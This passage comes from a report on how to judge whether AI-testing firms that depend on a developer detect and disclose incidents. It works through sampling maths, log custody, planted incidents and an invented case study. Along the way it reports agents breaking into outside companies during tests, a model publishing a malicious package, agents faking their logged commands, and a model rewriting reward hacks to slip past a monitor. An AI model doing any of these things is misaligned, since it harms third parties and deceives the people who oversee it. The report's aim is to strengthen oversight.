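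Charnock and colleagues favour a slower route for embedded evaluators, in which a serious concern reaches the government only if the developer's board or other oversight body has failed to deal with it. This route works for a weakness in a monitoring system, which the developer may fix after a warning, but it would take too long for a break-in that the victim doesn't yet know about. They also suggest that the contract preserve any whistleblowing rights, so that an individual evaluator could go to the authorities if the agreed route failed.

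In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, Longpre, Klyman and colleagues (2025) adapt coordinated disclosure to AI. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for researchers. They want developers to run broad disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action. They also call for a coordination centre to pass reports to everyone affected, because a trick that defeats one company's model often works on others.

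Such a centre would have suited Irregular's case, in which the same fault affected four developers' tests. It could have told all four at once and checked that each had contacted the organisations its models had entered. But the proposal concerns flaws more than incidents, so the centre would need staff who could trace victims and reach them at weekends. It would also need funding that does not depend on a few developers' goodwill.

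## Checking a tied detector and reading its silence

Often the only detector that can observe the relevant systems depends on the developer's business or goodwill. An outsider can still test how many incidents it detects and how many of those it reports, and then work out how strongly a lack of reports suggests that no incidents occurred. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented unless the text names a source.

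### Rereading a random sample

In a back-check, someone other than the detector rereads a random sample of its test runs, much as engineering colleges repeated auditors' readings in Gujarat. Suppose 2% of runs hold an incident that the detector did not report. A run drawn at random has a 98% chance of being clean, so 150 such runs are all clean with probability 0.98^150, or about 5%. The chance of finding at least one unreported incident is therefore

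1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95%

This assumes that the person rereading the runs recognises every incident in them. If she recognises only 70% of incidents, the share of runs in which she can find one falls to 1.4%, and her chance of success falls to 88%. She would need to read 213 runs to bring it back to 95%.

Rarer incidents are much harder to find this way. If 1% of runs contain an incident, rereading 150 runs finds at least one 78% of the time. At 0.1%, it does so only 14% of the time. Real incidents may be rarer still. Anthropic initially found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%. A random sample of 150 would have included at least one of the six about 0.6% of the time. A 95% chance of including one would have required rereading about 55,000 runs, or 39% of the total.

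A sample with no incidents is also easy to misread. Finding none in 150 runs makes an incident rate above 2% unlikely, but a rate of 1% would still produce a clean sample 22% of the time. In a batch of 10,000 runs, a 1% rate would mean about 100 undiscovered incidents.

For rare incidents, it makes more sense to run a quick check on every run and read closely only what stands out. Anthropic did this after its first search missed an incident. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed and that also had internet access. The set contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, three months before the earliest case Anthropic had disclosed. No sample of the original 141,006 runs could have revealed it. Anthropic then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had its model Claude review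 the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and no others as serious.

That search is far stronger evidence than a small sample, but Anthropic ran it on its own records with its own model. An outsider could check the search by rereading a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the screen did not flag.

### Who must hold the logs

A back-check works only if the person doing it, or a custodian who answers to neither the detector nor the developer, holds the complete logs and draws the sample. If the detector picks the 150 runs, or can edit them first, the 95% figure is not valid.

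The safest arrangement is for the test systems to send their logs to the custodian during the tests, before anyone knows which runs contain incidents. The custodian should also compare the number of runs in the logs with a separate record, such as the bill for computing time. Suppose the developer paid for 10,000 runs and the logs contain 9,700. At a 2% incident rate, 10,000 runs would produce about 200 incidents, and the 300 missing runs could include all of them.

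*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades evidence by who could have altered it without being caught. An AI agent's own account of what it did ranks lowest, followed by logs controlled by the agent's provider. Records witnessed by an outsider rank higher because later changes will show. Records produced inside protected hardware rank highest because the hardware makes it possible to detect fabrication from the start.

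They also warn that an unaltered record can be incomplete. A faithful copy of a log that stopped halfway through a test provides no evidence about the second half. The custodian should therefore state which runs and dates the logs cover, whether each recording finished, and what is missing.

Agents under test can tamper with records too. METR found that agents had faked some of their recorded commands in about 7% of the transcripts it examined after the attack on Hugging Face, though only in small trials. Its transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on their message board. A back-checker could compare the transcripts with network records from a machine that the agents cannot reach.

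Even complete logs may not show whether an agent had permission to do what it did. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to interview staff and run the models themselves, as well as read full transcripts.

### Planting known incidents

Back-checks estimate how many incidents went unreported but do not show whether the detector missed or hid them. To tell which happened, a checker can plant known incidents in the detector's work, then compare the list of planted incidents with the detector's internal files and the reports it sent out.

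Suppose a checker plants 40 incidents. The detector's files mention 32 of them, and it proposes to tell the affected party about 16 of those. It noticed 80% of the incidents (32 ÷ 40) and reported 50% of those it noticed (16 ÷ 32), so it reported 40% overall, like the tied detector in the earlier example. With only 40 planted incidents, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%.

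A planted incident can be live, such as an agent breaking into a dummy company's server that the checker owns, or it can be a doctored record. *EnvOS* (2026) describes a test that used doctored records to check software that evaluates AI agents. The researchers changed details in preserved records, such as the time of an event, and checked whether the software raised the objection they expected. They ran one set of these tests only once and kept it hidden from the AI agents that had built the software. A checker could test a testing firm the same way, by adding an outside connection to a real log and seeing whether the firm flags it.

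Secrecy about planted incidents matters even more when people do the detecting. A detector that recognises the planted incidents can report all of them and leave out real ones. The developer's contract managers should not know either, because they might warn the detector. The checker needs to tell the authority about the exercise in advance, so that someone can step in before a report of a planted incident sets off a police investigation.

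The result also depends on how hard the planted cases are to detect. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its training monitors on known cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. The monitors reliably detected about 90%. Anthropic then had the model repeatedly rewrite the hacks with access to the monitor's reasoning, and about 40% of the rewritten hacks it tested fell below the threshold for a serious case. Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hostile, but it shows how much a score can depend on who designs the test.

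Real incidents make good planted test cases because nobody designed them to be easy to detect. Anthropic replayed its own break-ins to see whether its newer monitors would have caught them. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. A human analyst could make the same mistake, so some planted cases should include a plausible but false explanation.

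A high score means little without the number of false alarms, since a detector that flagged every run would find every planted incident. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend publishing both figures or neither.

Tests with planted incidents probably make a tied detector look more reliable than it is. Its analysts may suspect a test after the first few, and the developer is unlikely to punish anyone for reporting a fake break-in. These tests are therefore better at measuring whether a detector notices incidents than whether it would report a real one when doing so could lose it a contract.

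### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors watch the same systems, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of what both missed. Biologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one detector finds 12 incidents, another finds 10, and six appear on both lists. The second detector found six of the first one's 12, which suggests that it finds about half of all incidents. If its 10 incidents are half of the total, the total is

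12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

Together the two found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different incidents, so both missed about four of the estimated 20. With such small numbers, one match more or less changes the estimate a lot. Five matches would give a total of 24, and seven would give about 17.

The estimate relies on the detectors working independently, and two detectors that use the same logs do not. Suppose there are 30 incidents, but 10 left no trace in the logs that both detectors read. One detector could still find 12 of the other 20 and the second could find 10, with 6 in common. The formula would again give 20, which omits the 10 incidents that left no trace.

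The same thing can happen when the developer pays both detectors. If both withhold the ten incidents that would most embarrass the developer, those ten appear on neither list, and the formula again gives 20. The estimate can also be too high if the detectors divide the work. If one watches by day and the other by night, they will have few findings in common even if together they miss nothing.

The formula offers almost no reassurance when applied to Anthropic's two searches. The first search found three incidents, and the wider second search found the same three plus one more, so the formula estimates a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, with none left to find. That estimate is weak because the same company ran both searches on its own records and already knew about all four incidents when it began the second.

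Ghanem and Al-Bander apply a formula for this problem, written here with its square root in full. If detectors A and B miss an incident with probabilities *a* and *b*, and their misses have correlation *r*, then

P(both miss) = *ab* + *r* × √(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

If two detectors each miss 10% of incidents and their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same incident only 1% of the time. If their misses have a correlation of 0.44, that rises to about 5%, and with a correlation of 1, the second detector adds nothing. The 0.44 comes from an earlier finding that nine AI judges, built on seven families of models, were equivalent to only about two independent judges. They were rating AI systems' answers, not looking for incidents, so the 5% is only an illustration. Still, two testing firms that use the same AI model to read their logs should not count as two detectors.

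A tied detector is best paired with an organization that has different evidence and a different source of income. PyPI, for example, did not need transcripts from Anthropic or Irregular to remove the malicious package.

### What silence is worth

A detector's silence is evidence that no incident occurred only to the extent that the detector would have reported one. If 300 of 1,000 similar batches of tests contain an incident, a detector that reports an incident with probability 0.72, like the untied one in the earlier example, will report 216 of them and stay silent about 84. It will also be silent about the 700 clean batches, so 84 of the 784 silent cases, or about 11%, contain an incident. Its silence therefore reduces the chance of an incident from 30% to about 11%.

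The same calculation for a tied detector, with a probability of 0.40, gives 180 ÷ 880, or about 20%. In general, if *p* is the chance of an incident before hearing anything and *d* is the probability that the detector would report one, then

P(incident, given silence) = *p*(1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *pd*)

| Probability of a report | Incidents reported | Incidents hidden by silence | Chance of an incident after silence |
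|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 285 | 15 | 2% |
| 0.72 | 216 | 84 | 11% |
| 0.40 | 120 | 180 | 20% |
| 0.30 | 90 | 210 | 23% |
| 0 | 0 | 300 | 30% |

One detector can belong in several rows. If it reports about 95% of incidents to the developer but only about 30% to the affected party, as in the earlier example, its silence should reassure the developer far more than the affected party.

The bottom row describes a detector that was not running. Charnock and colleagues write that OpenAI had reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic. But the monitors that read its models' reasoning did not run on the hacking evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face, so the lack of alerts from them was no evidence about those tests.

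Silence from a second detector helps only if that detector decides independently whether to speak. If the detectors with probabilities of 0.72 and 0.40 are independent and both stay silent, the chance of an incident falls to about 7%. If one lawyer at the developer decides what both may publish, the chance could stay close to 11%. The same applies to repeated silence from one firm, because a contract that prevented it from speaking in January will also prevent it in February.

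The starting figure of 30% also needs a basis. At the rate found in Anthropic's first search, a batch of about 8,400 runs would have a 30% chance of at least one break-in. But four of the six runs attacked the same company, so break-ins seem to come in clusters, and a typical batch probably has a lower chance. A known fault in the test environment would make that chance much higher.

Planted incidents and past conduct can help estimate how likely a detector is to report an incident. METR relies on Anthropic for access, but it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and published its view that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This is good evidence that METR will criticise an argument in public, but weaker evidence that it would reveal a break-in, which could expose Anthropic to lawsuits.

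A detector's silence becomes more informative if the detector must regularly sign a statement such as "we read 8,400 runs in May and found no incidents." Staff who would let a matter drop may refuse to sign a false statement. If that raised the probability of reporting an incident from 0.40 to 0.60, the chance that an incident had occurred would be about 15% after a clean statement, compared with 20% after plain silence.

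### Warning signs in a report

A reader who cannot arrange any of these tests can still look for gaps in what the detector has published.

| Warning sign | What it can hide | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| No statement of who paid | Fees, free credits or a contract up for renewal | Every benefit from the developer, with its value |
| The developer set the scope | Incidents outside the agreed dates or systems | Who proposed the limits, and which requests the developer refused |
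| No dates of first notice | A long delay before anyone warned the affected party | The full sequence of dates for each incident |
| Unmarked redactions | Findings that the developer disliked | A mark at each cut, and whether the cuts affect the conclusions |
| "No open issues" without a count | Incidents that the firm has closed or given another name | The numbers found, closed and under review, and the number of runs read |
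| No model version or list of exclusions | Systems that nobody tested | The exact version, settings and parts left out |
| No end date | Changes made since the test | The conditions under which the finding lapses |

The number of incidents found matters because a firm that had found five break-ins and closed all five cases could truthfully use Irregular's phrase "no current open issues."

The last two rows follow from recommendations about audits. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version and conditions the evaluator examined, and that a new model version needs a fresh review. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically once their key assumptions no longer hold, which in AI can happen within days or weeks.

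METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face avoids most of these warning signs, and METR is open about the limits OpenAI set, so readers can allow for them. A warning sign is a reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that anyone hid an incident. A dishonest firm could fill in every line and still leave out a break-in.

A confident explanation given soon after the discovery also deserves caution. In July, Anthropic described the break-ins by its models as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models appeared to believe that they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had ignored or misread evidence that they were not in one, and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting its account publicly, but readers in July had only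 the milder version.

### Judging one testing firm from start to finish

In this invented example, a firm called Larch runs hacking tests for a developer called Morrow, and a hospital group wants to connect Morrow's model to its network. Larch has announced that it has "no open issues" from 8,400 test runs this spring, and the hospital group's security chief must decide how much to rely on that statement.

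She starts with the timeline of the one incident that is already public. Last year, on 3 March, an agent in a Larch test broke into a payroll company. Larch noticed on 10 March and told Morrow, the developer, the next day. It told the payroll company on 2 April, 23 days after noticing, and made a public statement on 20 April. Checking the facts could explain the first week of the 23-day delay, but Larch gives no reason for the rest.

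Next she lists the ties. Larch has a cash income of $12 million, including $3 million from Morrow. Morrow also provides computing credits that would cost $1 million to replace, so Larch's fee dependence is 4 ÷ 13, or about 31%. The contract is up for renewal in September. Nobody at Larch owns shares in Morrow. These ties would make Larch quick to tell Morrow and slow to tell anyone else, which fits the dates.

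Larch would also lose less money by staying silent. If speaking up raises the risk of losing $4 million of business by 30 percentage points, it costs Larch $1.2 million on average. Silence costs $0.5 million on average if there is a 5% chance of exposure and exposure would cost $10 million.

The way Larch was selected does not offset this, because Morrow chose Larch, pays it and can let the contract lapse. The contract terms are mixed, since Larch sees everything in its own test environment, but Morrow stores the logs and may cut any confidential passage from a report without marking the cut. Larch must tell Morrow about an incident within a day and needs Morrow's consent to tell anyone else. No law requires Larch to warn a victim.

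The security chief asks for checks, and Morrow agrees to two. In the first, a university team rereads 150 of the 8,400 runs and finds nothing. This is weak evidence that there were no break-ins, because the team had less than a 2% chance of picking a single affected run and Morrow held the logs. In the second, the team plants 20 incidents. Larch records 15 of them (75%), tells Morrow about 14 and asks for consent to warn the affected party about only seven (35%). The security chief cannot use the two-detector estimate, because nobody else watches these tests.

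She assumes a 30% chance that the spring tests contained an incident. Given that Larch reported none, the chance falls to 0.30 × 0.65 ÷ (1 − 0.30 × 0.35), or about 22%. The 35% detection rate comes from only 20 planted incidents, so anything from 16% to 26% is plausible. These figures may be too low, because Larch risked nothing by reporting a fake and may report real incidents less often.

She concludes that Morrow can mostly rely on Larch to tell it about incidents, but the hospital cannot treat Larch's announcement as a clean result. She asks Larch how many incidents it found and closed, limits what the model can reach on the hospital's network, and keeps her own logs. She also asks Morrow to promise in the contract to warn the hospital directly.

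New facts could change that verdict in either direction:

| New fact | How it changes the calculation | Chance of an incident after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Larch may warn victims without consent, and now does so for 14 of 20 new plants | Probability of a report rises to 0.70 | 11% |
| An outside custodian screens every run, would catch 80% of what Larch withholds, and finds nothing | Most hidden incidents would have come out | 5% |
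| Larch's staff had recognised the plants, and the true probability of a report is 0.10 | Silence means almost nothing | 28% |
| Another of Larch's clients discloses a break-in through the same test environment | Starting chance rises to 60% | 49% |

The last of these would be the most urgent, though it would not be new evidence about Larch's honesty. In that case, the security chief should disconnect the model until someone outside both companies has read the network records for all 8,400 runs.
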